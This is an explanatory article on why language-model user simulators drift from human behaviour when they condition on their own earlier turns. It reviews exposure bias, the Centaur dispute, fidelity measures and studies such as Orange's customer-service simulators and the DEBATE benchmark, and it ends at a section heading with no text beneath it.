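# How simulated conversations drift from human behaviour when a language model conditions on its own earlier turns

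## What does it mean for a simulated conversation to run on its own output?

In a simulated conversation, a language model writes some or all of the turns in place of people. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To write a turn, the software draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the model produces an end-of-turn marker. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) describes this loop and uses the usual name for such models, autoregressive, which means that each new prediction depends on the earlier ones.

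A conversation can be described in the same way, with turns in place of words. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a conversation as an ordered sequence of turns, each consisting of a speaker and an utterance. The simulator must model the probability of the next utterance given all earlier turns, called the history, and whatever it has been told about the speaker. A model that writes the turns of a person, real or described, is a simulated speaker, and one that plays the human user of an AI assistant is a user simulator.

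People use simulated speakers mostly because real ones are slow and expensive. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants for an airline and a retailer, a model plays a customer from a written description of the customer's goal. The assistant looks things up and changes records, and a program then checks whether the database has ended in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues needed 451 paid participants to run the same 165 tasks with people (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). Safety tests also use simulated speakers. In Petri, a toolbox that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, an "auditor" model simulates a scenario around the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

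Simulators are also used to train assistants. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores on its own attempts, requires many conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that a simulator can supply them without exposing people to a half-trained assistant. Social scientists have a more ambitious purpose. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defines such simulation as generating data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects.

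### One conversation, three histories

In an invented example, a sister and brother, Mara and Jon, exchange six text messages. Mara asks whether Jon can fetch their mother's piano on Saturday (turn 1). Jon replies that he has sold his van (2). Mara writes that the buyers of the house get the keys on Friday (3). Jon asks whether anyone has measured the stairs (4). Mara says nobody has and tells him to ask Dad (5). Jon agrees to fetch the piano if she pays for a rental van (6). A researcher has a record of this exchange and wants to know how well a model can write it.

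In next-turn prediction, the model receives turns 1 to 3 as Mara and Jon wrote them, and it writes turn 4. Suppose that it has Jon apologise and promise to rent a van. The researcher compares this with the real question about the stairs, discards it, and puts the real question back. For turn 5 the model then starts from four real turns, and nothing of the invented promise survives. The history is human at every step. (Within a turn the model still builds on its own words, since each word depends on the ones before it. What next-turn prediction does is wipe the slate at the end of the turn.)

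The researcher could instead run a rollout, in which the model continues from the three human turns and every turn it generates stays in the history. From turn 5 on, that history contains both human and generated turns. It includes the promise in turn 4, which Jon never wrote but Mara now has to answer. She might thank him, and turn 6 would then answer her thanks. The conversation has now dropped the stairs, Dad and the question of who pays, although each message may be a plausible reply to the one before.

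In a full rollout, the model also writes turn 1, from a short description such as "a sister and brother arrange to move a piano". The whole history is then the model's own output, with no words from Mara or Jon.

The self-generated share of the history makes the difference between these set-ups exact. When the model is about to write turn *t*, there are *t* − 1 earlier turns. If the model wrote *g* of them, the share is

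*s*(*t*) = *g* / (*t* − 1).

The share is undefined at turn 1 because there is no history yet. The table lists who wrote the turn that stays in the conversation, and then the share of the history at that point.

| Turn | Next-turn prediction | Rollout after three human turns | Full rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Mara) | human, no history | human, no history | model, no history |
| 2 (Jon) | human, 0/1 | human, 0/1 | model, 1/1 |
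| 3 (Mara) | human, 0/2 | human, 0/2 | model, 2/2 |
| 4 (Jon) | human, 0/3 | model, 0/3 | model, 3/3 |
| 5 (Mara) | human, 0/4 | model, 1/4 | model, 4/4 |
| 6 (Jon) | human, 0/5 | model, 2/5 | model, 5/5 |

If a rollout starts with *k* human turns and the model writes the rest, the model's share of the earlier turns is (*t* − 1 − *k*)/(*t* − 1) when it writes turn *t*. This share rises towards 1 without reaching it. With three human turns at the start, for example, it is 27/30, or 0.9, when the model writes turn 31. The share is measured in turns, not words, so a one-word reply counts as much as a long paragraph. It also describes only the model's input, so whether a higher share makes the output less human has to be tested empirically.

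Fidelity is how closely simulated turns or conversations match human ones on a stated measure, such as vocabulary or how often a speaker disagrees. Drift is a fall in fidelity over the turns of a rollout. A simulated speaker can have low fidelity without drift if it is unlike people from its first message. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compared opening messages to an AI assistant on a measure of how much vocabulary differs between messages. Real users scored 94.01%, while OpenAI's assistant model GPT-4o, instructed to act as a user, scored 74.42%. Self-generated turns cannot have caused that gap, because an opening message has no history.

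Scores for whole conversations are harder to interpret because a single score cannot show whether a simulator became less like people as the conversation went on or was unlike them from the start. Zhou's team combined several comparisons of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, well below the 92.7 that people scored when compared with other people.

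### Who writes the other side

A researcher who wants to simulate only Jon still needs a live person or a model to write new replies for Mara, because her recorded ones may not fit what the model writes for him. For example, once the model has replaced Jon's question about the stairs with a promise to rent a van, Mara's recorded answer, that nobody has and he should ask Dad, no longer makes sense.

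A user simulator nearly always talks to another model, because its role is to play someone using an AI assistant. In the simplest set-up that Suh and colleagues compared, a model plays the user from the first message onward, so at every later user turn it has written half of the history and the assistant the other half. In another, a real user writes the opening message and the model takes over afterwards. By the fifth user turn, the last one they allow, the history holds eight turns, of which the simulator wrote three, the assistant four and a person one. The person therefore wrote only 1/8 of the history, which the self-generated share of 3/8 doesn't show by itself. The line between a model's own text and another model's is also not always sharp. Here, the simulator and the assistant were different sizes of the same model family, Qwen2.5.

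When one model writes both Mara and Jon, it has written every message after the opening, whichever character's name is on it. The same is true when models play every member of a group. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had models play all four members of a discussion group. Each character then writes only about a quarter of the conversation, but there are no human messages to bring the discussion back towards what people would have said.

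### The mismatch between training and use

Some simulated speakers are ordinary assistant models instructed to act like a person. Others come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model to reproduce given examples. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, describe the standard method, which is to collect logs of real conversations and train the model to raise the probability of each human turn given the real conversation up to that point. *Flipping the Dialogue* turns a conversation with *K* user turns into *K* + 1 training examples, with the extra one teaching the model when to stop. About 344,000 logged conversations with ChatGPT yielded more than a million examples. In every example, the history is what the user and the assistant actually wrote.

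A rollout uses the result differently. The change fits in one line, with the training condition on the left and the condition of use on the right:

*p*(next turn | human history) → *p*(next turn | self-generated history)

The model is the same on both sides, with the same internal settings. Only the material after the bar differs.

Running on its own output would do no harm if the model had learned the human probabilities perfectly. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its turns, each given the turns before it. A model that got every one of these right would produce whole conversations in the same proportions as people do, so its own histories would be indistinguishable from human ones. Schmidt uses this product rule to argue that training on true histories is not a mistake in itself, and that the problem is generalisation, meaning how well a model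 handles histories unlike those in its training data. That seems right. An imperfect model writes a slightly odd turn 4, and turn 5 then has to follow from a kind of history that training may not have covered. The product rule applies less directly to an assistant model that is only instructed to play a person, because the last stages of its training aimed at good assistant answers rather than human turns.

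The problem is older than chatbots. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described it for models that generate captions, parse sentences and label speech. In training, the model received the true previous item, but in use it had only its own last guess, so an early mistake could lead to a situation it had never seen in training. In their speech experiment, a model that labelled short slices of audio had an error rate of 15.0% when it received the true previous labels and 46.0% when it used its own. Using its own labels may not account for the whole difference, because the two figures come from different portions of the data and different ways of choosing the labels. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the mismatch exposure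 bias, because in training the model is exposed only to real data and never to its own predictions.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from words to turns and derives a bound on the damage. In its example, a model tutoring mathematics makes a small mistake in its first turn, and the pupil objects or gets confused. If the model has trained only on logs of expert tutoring, it has never had to recover from its own mistakes, and it may well make things worse. The model in this example is an assistant, but a simulated speaker is in the same position whenever the histories it trained on were all human.

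### Three problems that look similar

Long inputs can hurt a language model's performance regardless of who wrote them. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell as inputs grew, even when the model could retrieve every relevant fact and nothing distracting remained. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that length is the cause. In its retrieval task, 32,000 tokens of neutral filler did not reduce a small model's performance, but material resembling the fact it had to find did. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns solving a problem after retrieval and the second concerns retrieval itself. A human-written history of the same length and similar content would be just as hard for the model, and six messages about a piano are far too short to cause this problem.

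A second related effect is the weakening of a model's persona, the character its instructions assign to it. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models became less faithful to their assigned characters over long dialogues and more like the same models with no persona, even though the dialogues were well within the length the models could handle. The effect varies with the type of conversation and the model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models moved far from their default assistant character in conversations about therapy or philosophy, but only slightly in coding and writing. Among the 23 models in *ContextEcho* (2026), some changed almost immediately in long coding sessions and others only after tens of steps.

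The literature calls this persona drift, which can be confusing because the drift is measured against the assigned character, not against human conversation. A model could stay "Jon, practical, a bit stingy" for a hundred turns and still write nothing that a real Jon would write. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) gives a common explanation, which is that the instructions at the start carry less weight as the conversation grows. That could happen whoever wrote the later turns. Experiments do not always separate this effect of length from the effect of the model reading its own output. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that the much-cited finding of Li and colleagues (2024), that a persona slips within eight rounds, came from a model talking to itself. Length and self-generated text therefore increased together. Separating them would require giving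 the same model human turns of equal length and checking whether the persona slips just as fast.

Model collapse, finally, is a feedback loop through training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the term for the decline of generative models when each new generation trains on more and more text from earlier ones. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) distinguishes replacing the real data at each generation from adding generated text alongside it, and the severity of the danger depends on which happens. A rollout involves no retraining. Its feedback loop runs only through the conversation history, and a new conversation starts without the old turns. The two problems combine if someone trains the next model on saved rollouts.

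## Why can good next-turn prediction hide the loss, and how can it be measured?

A simple rule can predict a person well and still be useless for simulating that person. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine 1 pays more often for the first 50 trials, and machine 2 pays more often after that. The person starts with machine 1, notices that it is paying less often, and plays machine 2 from trial 55 to the end. If the rule "the next choice will be the same as the last one" uses the person's real last choice each time, it is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, missing only the switch. If it uses its own last choice instead, it plays the same machine 100 times.

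This rule is the repetition model. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses it to distinguish predictive performance from generative performance. Predictive performance is forecasting one choice at a time from a person's real choices, which is next-turn prediction. Generative performance is producing the whole sequence alone, which is a rollout. The paper's version of the model repeats the last choice with a fixed probability, so it sometimes switches, but never because of a reward.

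The rule predicts well because the real choices it copies already reflect the rewards that the person noticed. In a rollout, it copies its own earlier choices, which don't contain that information. The same problem can arise in simulated conversations. An annoyed customer is usually still annoyed one message later, so a simulator can predict the customer's mood correctly throughout a real complaint without reproducing what eventually calms a customer down.

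### The dispute over Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced a language model of that name to predict and simulate people in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 160 experiments written out as text, with 60,092 participants and more than ten million choices. They then measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices of participants it had not trained on, given each participant's real earlier choices. Their score is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log *p* over all choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and specialised cognitive models 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the real choice a probability of about 64% (*e*^−0.44), and Llama about 56%.

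These results all measure next-turn prediction, but the same paper also reports rollouts, which it calls open-loop simulations and describes as a much stronger test. In the horizon task, participants get either one or six free choices between two slot machines, which shows whether they explore more when they have more time to use what they learn. Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. The two-step task distinguishes people who repeat rewarded choices from people who plan ahead, and Centaur's runs included both types and mixtures of the two, as the human data did. In the third experiment, participants predicted another player's moves in economic games. Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial players 35% of the time, and the original participants had also found the artificial players harder to predict.

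In August 2025, Namazova and colleagues published a less favourable comparison. Their first task was a reversal task like the one above, with payout chances of 80% and 20% that swapped after trial 50. Centaur predicted the reference choices better than Llama did, but Llama was the better simulator. When Centaur ran alone, it adapted less after the swap. In some runs it never changed machine, and in others it switched between the two as if choosing at random.

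However, the reference choices in this task did not come from people. They came from the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard learning rule that updates the estimated value *V* of an option after each reward *r*:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

With α = 0.5, the value used here, each estimate moves halfway towards the latest reward. The result therefore shows that Centaur could predict a simple artificial learner's choices without reproducing its behaviour. Extending this finding to people relies on older experiments in which people and animals reversed their choices several trials after such a swap.

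The horizon task is better evidence because its data came from people. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model. In its rollouts, however, the length of the horizon had no visible effect, and the share of best choices did not rise over the trials as it did for people. This is hard to reconcile with what Binz and colleagues found on the same task. The discrepancy may arise partly because they compared summaries of whole runs (the reward earned and a parameter for exploration), while the critics tracked the share of best choices from trial to trial. A simulator can roughly match the summaries even if its choices don't change over the trials as people's do.

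The last task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Participants must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and adapt when it changes. A specialised model both predicted and generated human behaviour better than Centaur on this task, so Centaur's prediction results did not hide its weakness in generation.

Binz's group does not appear to have published a reply to these results, although the critics thank Marcel Binz for feedback on using and evaluating the model. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), by other critics, argues instead that Centaur proposes no mechanisms and so models behaviour without cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, report that language models not trained on the two-step task came close to Centaur's fit when given only retrieved text about the task's structure. Both points matter for a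 theory of the mind but much less for simulation, because a simulator that generates the right behaviour can be useful without explaining it.

Prediction can also be poor from the start. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) had models play repeated games in which a hidden rule set each move, and scored them on both true histories and histories they had generated. Two of the models, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5-mini, had trouble applying the rule even on true histories. Both tests are needed to tell this failure from one that appears when early mistakes feed into later moves.

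### Missing information and model error

A rollout can match a real conversation less closely than next-turn prediction does for two reasons, one of which does not come from an error in the model. An invented example with exact numbers shows this.

Suppose half of a population is agreeable and agrees with 80% of what they hear, while the other half is stubborn and agrees with 20%. A model has learned these figures exactly but has no information about which kind of speaker it has to simulate. The real person is stubborn.

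At the first turn the model can only forecast agreement with probability 0.50. Suppose that it then receives the person's real first answer. If the person disagreed, the chance that they are stubborn rises to 80%, and the forecast for the next answer becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the person agreed, the same reasoning gives 0.68. A stubborn person disagrees 80% of the time, so the average forecast at the second turn is

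0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.39.

In a rollout the model starts from its own first answer, which is agreement half the time. The average forecast at the second turn is then 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.50. The model has gained no information about the person, because its own answer contained none. The same calculation gives the following averages for later turns. The last two columns show how often an answer drawn from the model's forecast would match the real person's answer.

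| Turn | Average forecast, human history | Average forecast, own history | Match, human history | Match, own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 62% | 50% |

The gap between the two set-ups grows from turn to turn because next-turn prediction improves, while the rollout is still as good as it was at the first turn. The growing gap therefore doesn't show that the rollout is getting worse. Even with a very long human history, the match would never exceed 68%, because a stubborn person does not give the same answer every time.

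The rollouts also match the population exactly. In 34% of them the speaker agrees in both of the first two turns, in 34% the speaker disagrees in both, and in 32% the answers differ, which are the same shares that real speakers drawn at random produce. Each rollout soon settles into one of the two kinds of speaker, and half settle into each. But the rollouts can't reliably settle into the kind that a particular person is, because the model lacks that information. The match to the population suffers only if the model itself is wrong.

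A faulty version of the model still opens with agreement half of the time, but then repeats the previous answer with probability 0.9, whereas the correct probability at the second turn is 0.68. In a rollout, this error makes 73% of simulated speakers give the same answer four times in a row, compared with 41% of real speakers. Yet in next-turn prediction, the faulty model matches the real person's second answer 64% of the time, compared with 56% for the exact model, because it usually copies the person's real first answer, which the person is likely to repeat.

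The negative log-likelihood that Binz and colleagues used would rank these two models correctly, because it heavily penalises the faulty one whenever a speaker changes their answer. But it still measures only how the model behaves after human histories.

### What each kind of measure can detect

Paired similarity compares a simulated turn with the turn that the real person wrote at the same point. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Real or Robotic?* on logged conversations between people and chatbots. They gave a model the person's opening message and the chatbot's reply, and had it write the third turn, which is the person's second message. They stopped there to keep the influence of further turns, real or simulated, out of the comparison, and most conversations in their data end by then anyway. Nine models, each with 46 different prompts, continued 2,000 English conversations,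 producing 828,000 simulated messages. On 21 measures of vocabulary, syntax, meaning and style, the simulated messages correlated only weakly with what people had written.

A weak correlation alone does not show that a simulator is bad, since two people might also answer the same chatbot differently. Twelve of the researchers therefore did the task themselves and wrote 1,273 third turns. Their turns were closer to the original users' than the models' were in syntax, but no closer in vocabulary, meaning or style. The models were much worse at predicting when a user would leave. Of the 2,000 real users, 1,239 left after the chatbot's first reply, but the simulators continued in 87.1% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the model. On a score that combines missed and false endings, the best model reached 0.21, compared with 0.55 for a coin toss and 0.60 for the human annotators. Humans had written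 all the earlier user turns, so the models' reading of their own output cannot be the cause.

Correlation shows whether the simulator writes longer messages for people who write longer messages, but not whether those messages are the right length. A simulator that made every message three times too long could still have a perfect correlation.

Distribution comparisons drop the pairing and ask whether simulated users, taken together, behave as real users do. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks on eight dimensions, including intent, feedback, emotion and length. For features that fall into categories, they used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the real and simulated shares:

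*TV* = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

If real users agree 50% of the time and simulated users 60% of the time, the distance is 0.1. Such comparisons show problems that are invisible in any one conversation, where a wordy user is believable. Real users averaged 7.01 turns and 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini, told only to act as a human user, also averaged 7.01 turns but wrote 418 words.

The result depends on which features the researcher counts. The faulty model above agrees exactly half of the time at every turn, so comparing answers turn by turn would not reveal its error, which appears only in sequences. Averages can also hide errors. For each behaviour, the index by Zhou and colleagues divides twice the smaller of the human and simulated figures by their sum. Where the figure is an average, a set of identical simulated customers could get a perfect score by matching the human average.

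An average over all customers can also hide a larger error in one group. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 real sales conversations of a matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. The simulator received each real conversation up to some point and wrote the customer's next message. A second model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored higher than the real ones by an average of 0.09 points for customers who later paid and 0.40 points for those who never did. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones.

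When Chen told the simulator it could be uninterested or impatient, the average error fell to about a fifth of its previous level. But the difference between the two groups hardly changed, because the simulator was now not keen enough when simulating buyers. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested, but not for the right people, and that better instructions cannot fix this.

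This conclusion may be too strong, because missing information would produce the same pattern. The simulator was not told who would eventually pay. Even with exactly the right probabilities, it would be too keen for future non-buyers and not keen enough for future buyers, just as the exact model above overestimates agreement from stubborn speakers (0.39 instead of 0.20 at the second turn) and underestimates it from agreeable ones (0.61 instead of 0.80). Missing information cannot explain why the original simulator was too keen for both groups, but it could explain at least part of the difference that remained after the new instruction.

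A classifier test doesn't require choosing features in advance. The researcher mixes equal numbers of real and simulated texts, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. If the accuracy is *a*, the total variation distance between the two kinds of text is at least 2*a* − 1, so an accuracy of 0.75 means a distance of at least 0.5. An accuracy near 0.5 is weaker evidence that the texts are similar, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

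Finally, human judges compare a conversation with their own sense of how people talk. They notice a customer who contradicts himself or writes like a brochure, but they have little chance of noticing that a plausible type of customer appears twenty times as often in the simulations as in real conversations.

| Measure | Effect of missing information about one person | Effect of a wrong model of the population |
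|---|---|---|
| Paired similarity | lowers the score | usually lowers it, but can raise it |
| Distribution comparison | none, unless the groups depend on what the simulator could not know | visible if the chosen features differ |
| Classifier test on unpaired text | none | raises accuracy above 0.5 if the classifier can find the difference |
| Human judges | none, unless they also see the real person's conversation | visible if a single conversation looks odd |

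### The Orange customer-service study

These measures disagree most strikingly in *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026), a study from the telecommunications company Orange. The study drew on about 97,000 real chats between customers and technical-support staff, averaging 20 turns each. It used 87,677 of them to fine-tune six small language models, none with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each chat, GPT-4o-mini wrote one description of the customer and another of the support agent. The small models learned to write either side, given the matching description and the real conversation so far.

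In a turn-level test, the researchers then had a model write one customer message given the real chat up to that point. In a conversation-level test, one model wrote both sides of the whole chat, switching between the two descriptions at each turn. For both tests, the researchers trained a classifier based on mmBERT, a small multilingual language model, to separate real from simulated text. A simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases gave similar results.

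| Simulator | Classifier accuracy, single turns | Classifier accuracy, whole conversations | Human realism rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.779 | 0.977 | 1103 |
| Gemma-3-270m-it | 0.636 | 0.986 | 947 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.800 | 0.998 | 992 |
| GPT-4o-mini (not fine-tuned) | 0.929 | 1.000 | 845 |
| Real conversations | – | – | 1111 |

Gemma was the hardest model to detect in single turns, but Qwen was the hardest for the mmBERT classifier to detect in whole conversations. Anyone choosing a simulator by its single turns would have picked Gemma, which human judges placed well below both Qwen and Llama.

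The ratings in the last column come from 16 volunteers at the company, who compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. The researchers converted their votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Real conversations scored eight points higher than Qwen's, which on the usual Elo scale means that judges would prefer the real one about 51% of the time. Qwen scored slightly higher for the coherence of the customer, with 1064 against 1056. A classifier could identify Qwen's conversations almost without error, but people could hardly tell them from real ones.

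The human ratings look more certain than they are, because they rank five contestants from only 333 votes. When the researchers redrew the votes at random 1,000 times, real conversations ranked ahead of Qwen's in 59% of the draws. That is close to a tie, but a modest real difference is still possible. Some volunteers were not experts in technical support and may have missed unrealistic repairs, and replacing names and addresses to protect customers may have made the real chats look odd. Still, GPT-4o-mini ranked last for realism in every draw.

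The classifier also trained on many labelled examples from the simulator it had to detect, whereas the volunteers' guide contained three real conversations. Veyret and colleagues suggest that the classifier picks up differences in distribution that people cannot perceive. Each simulated chat may be believable even if the collection is not representative. GPT-4o-mini was no substitute for the volunteers as a judge. It gave its own conversations the highest marks for coherence and rated the real customers' conversations below those of several simulators.

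The rise from 0.779 to 0.977 may not be due only to the simulator running on its own output, because two other things changed along with the history. Missing information does not confound the comparison, since the classifier's score does not depend on whether a simulated customer resembles one particular person.

One possible reason the classifier is more accurate on whole conversations is that it has more text, about ten customer messages in each. If it judged each message separately with an accuracy of 0.779, made independent mistakes and took a majority vote, nine messages would be enough for an accuracy of 0.97. Real messages in one chat are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that nearly the whole rise in accuracy could occur even if the last message were no less human than the first.

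The other difference is the partner. In the single-turn test, the classifier had to detect a simulated customer message after a real conversation. In the whole-conversation test, the support agent was simulated too, so the classifier could also use flaws in the agent's messages. When the researchers paired Qwen's customer with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, accuracy rose to 1.000. Veyret and colleagues tested single turns as well because, as they acknowledge, the simulated agent may be what makes a conversation unrealistic. The study therefore shows that good single-turn results do not guarantee realistic conversations, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from the self-generated history.

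### A design that would isolate the effect

To measure the effect of self-generated history alone, an experiment would have to keep everything else the same. The simulator would write turn *t* of a conversation twice. The first time, it would receive the human history. The second time, it would receive the same history with *k* of the earlier turns replaced by turns it had written itself. With *F* for the fidelity of turn *t*, the effect is

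*F*(turn *t* | human history) − *F*(turn *t* | history with *k* turns replaced).

The self-generated share of the history rises from 0 to *k*/(*t* − 1), and the following things stay fixed:

- The position of the turn. People write differently at the start and the end of a conversation, so an average over all turns is not comparable with a score for late turns.
- The length of the history. Simulated users often write too much, and a longer input can be harder for a model whoever wrote it. The replacement turns should therefore be about as long as the originals.
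- The partner. The other speaker should be the same person or model in both versions, and ideally should write the same words.
- The amount of text that the researcher scores. Both versions should contribute one turn, not one turn and one conversation.

The condition about the partner is the hardest to meet. In the piano example, Mara's recorded answer about the stairs does not fit a history in which Jon never mentions them, and it also reveals what he really asked. New replies from Mara would fit, but they would change her side of the history as well. An experimenter could reasonably run both versions.

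Even this design would not separate missing information from model error, because replacing real turns with generated ones also removes facts about the real person. A third version of the history, with the *k* turns written by another human given the same role, could help. If that human's turns lower the match to the real person as much as the model's turns do, missing information is the likely cause.

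A low paired score at turn *t* does not necessarily indicate an error, because the real turn followed the real history, and the same person might sensibly have written something else after the generated one. The direct solution is to ask people to continue from the generated histories too, but this loses some of the savings that made simulation attractive.

Research on other tasks has used similar designs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) placed different numbers of errors in a model's history and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and because the turn was always the same, the length of the task could not explain the fall. However, the models were carrying out long sequences of steps with correct answers, not imitating people. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) rewrites the same earlier turns in better or worse prose, but it does so to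 test role-playing characters.

No public index of user simulators appears to use the full design. The index by Zhou and colleagues and the framework by Liu and colleagues both compare complete simulated conversations with those of human participants, but neither changes who wrote the earlier turns while keeping the rest constant.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, November 2026) reported a partial version of this measurement. It used 89 recorded sessions to simulate the users of coding agents, AI systems that write and change software. In one test the simulator wrote a single reply after the real history, and in another it wrote three replies in a row, with the agent's recorded turns between them. A language model rated how similar the replies were to the real ones, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Their own simulator fell from 53.2 on the first test to 44.9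 on the second, and a rival that had the user's real later messages in its instructions fell from 51.3 to 40.4. Two simulators with more generic replies started lower, so they had less room to fall, and went from 35.0 to 31.4 and from 26.3 to 24.8.

The agent's words stayed the same, which removes one confound from the Orange study, but others remain. The judge rated three replies together in one test and a single reply in the other. The agent's recorded turns answered what the real user had said, so they could both confuse the simulator and give it hints. The score also compares replies with those of one real user, so some of its fall may be due to missing information.

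*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full design. It tested nine models in the role of the controller during a recorded flight over San Francisco Bay, always using the pilot's real transmissions. At each of the 36 turns, the model wrote the controller's reply, and the history then kept either that reply or the real controller's. The study compared the two versions at the same turns, under five prompts, with three runs of each combination.

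Averaged over all prompts, giving the models the real history instead of their own made no clear difference. ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much wording two texts share in the same order, was only 0.010 higher, and only five of the nine models improved. With the simplest prompt there was no gain. But with a prompt that the researchers had deliberately overloaded with rules and examples, all nine models did better on the real history, by 0.057 on average. With the overloaded prompt and their own history, the models tended to answer "Roger" to a request that needed a proper instruction, and one "Roger" in the history made the next more likely. Similarity fell within the first ten turns and did not recover, whereas on the real history it stayed level to the end.

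In their conclusion, Ghazanfari and colleagues call the accumulation of errors a major source of failure, but their results support this only for the overloaded prompt. The effect of using the real history also depends on the measure. It improved the overlap in single words for all nine models under every prompt. But a language model acting as judge rated the replies slightly lower overall, and the score for avoiding invented facts fell from 2.9 to 2.4 out of 5. When the history included real controllers giving wind and pressure readings, the models also gave readings but made up the values.

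This is still limited evidence about simulated conversation in general. It covers one flight and very formal speech, and the pilot never reacts to a wrong instruction. The comparison does not control for history length, and a history full of one-word replies is much shorter than the real one. The real controller's turns also contain current details, such as wind and pressure readings, that the model could not have known, so even the gain under the overloaded prompt may be partly due to missing information.

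## How much resemblance to people is lost as generated turns replace human ones?

The air-traffic experiment compared two histories, one with the real controller's turns and one with the model's. Chuang and colleagues studied ordinary conversation and added an intermediate condition. In the first version of their DEBATE benchmark, from October 2025, they tested models on histories that were fully human, a mixture of human and generated text, or almost entirely generated. In later versions, they dropped the mixed condition but measured changes of opinion more carefully, and they reached the opposite conclusion about whether fine-tuning helps.

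### Four strangers and their simulated counterparts

The human data come from US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Groups of four strangers each discussed one controversial statement for 25 to 30 minutes. Each person first gave a private opinion on a six-point scale, from "certainly disagree" (−2.5) to "certainly agree" (+2.5), and wrote a short reason for it. In each of the three rounds that followed, participants had two minutes to write a public, tweet-style post, then saw a partner's post and chatted with that partner for four minutes. Partners rotated, so everyone chatted once with each of the other three. At the end, everyone gave a private opinion again.

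The researchers collected private opinions because people sometimes say things in company that they don't believe. They used two sets of statements. The seven "Depth" topics, such as the claim that the position of the planets at birth can influence personality, have an accepted factual answer, and about 20 groups discussed each. The 100 "Breadth" topics, such as "Euthanasia can be justified", come from two international opinion surveys and have no accepted factual answer. About six groups discussed each.

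The researchers then set up a simulated speaker for every participant, with one model playing all four members of a group. Each speaker's instructions contain the person's age, education, politics, religion and other demographic details, their initial private opinion and written reason for it, and their first post. The speaker also receives the posts and chats that the person would have seen so far. Even the most fully generated discussion therefore starts with a good deal of real text about each member.

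The first version had three settings, which differ in what else is real:

- In next-message prediction, all earlier posts and chat messages are the real ones.
- In the mixed setting, the posts of all three rounds are real, but the model generates the chats.
- In the full simulation, only the first-round posts are real, and the model generates everything after them.

The self-generated share of the history rises unevenly across these settings. Suppose a simulated participant is about to write the fifth and last message of the third chat (five is roughly the average length). Its history then contains six posts and fourteen chat messages. The model generated none of these 20 items in next-message prediction, 14 (70%) in the mixed setting, and 18 (90%) in the full simulation. In the first round, however, the mixed setting and the full simulation are identical, because the only posts so far are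 real in both. Averaging scores over all three rounds therefore understates how much the two settings differ in rounds 2 and 3. If each round contributes about equally to the average, the difference in those rounds is about one and a half times the published one.

### What the three settings show

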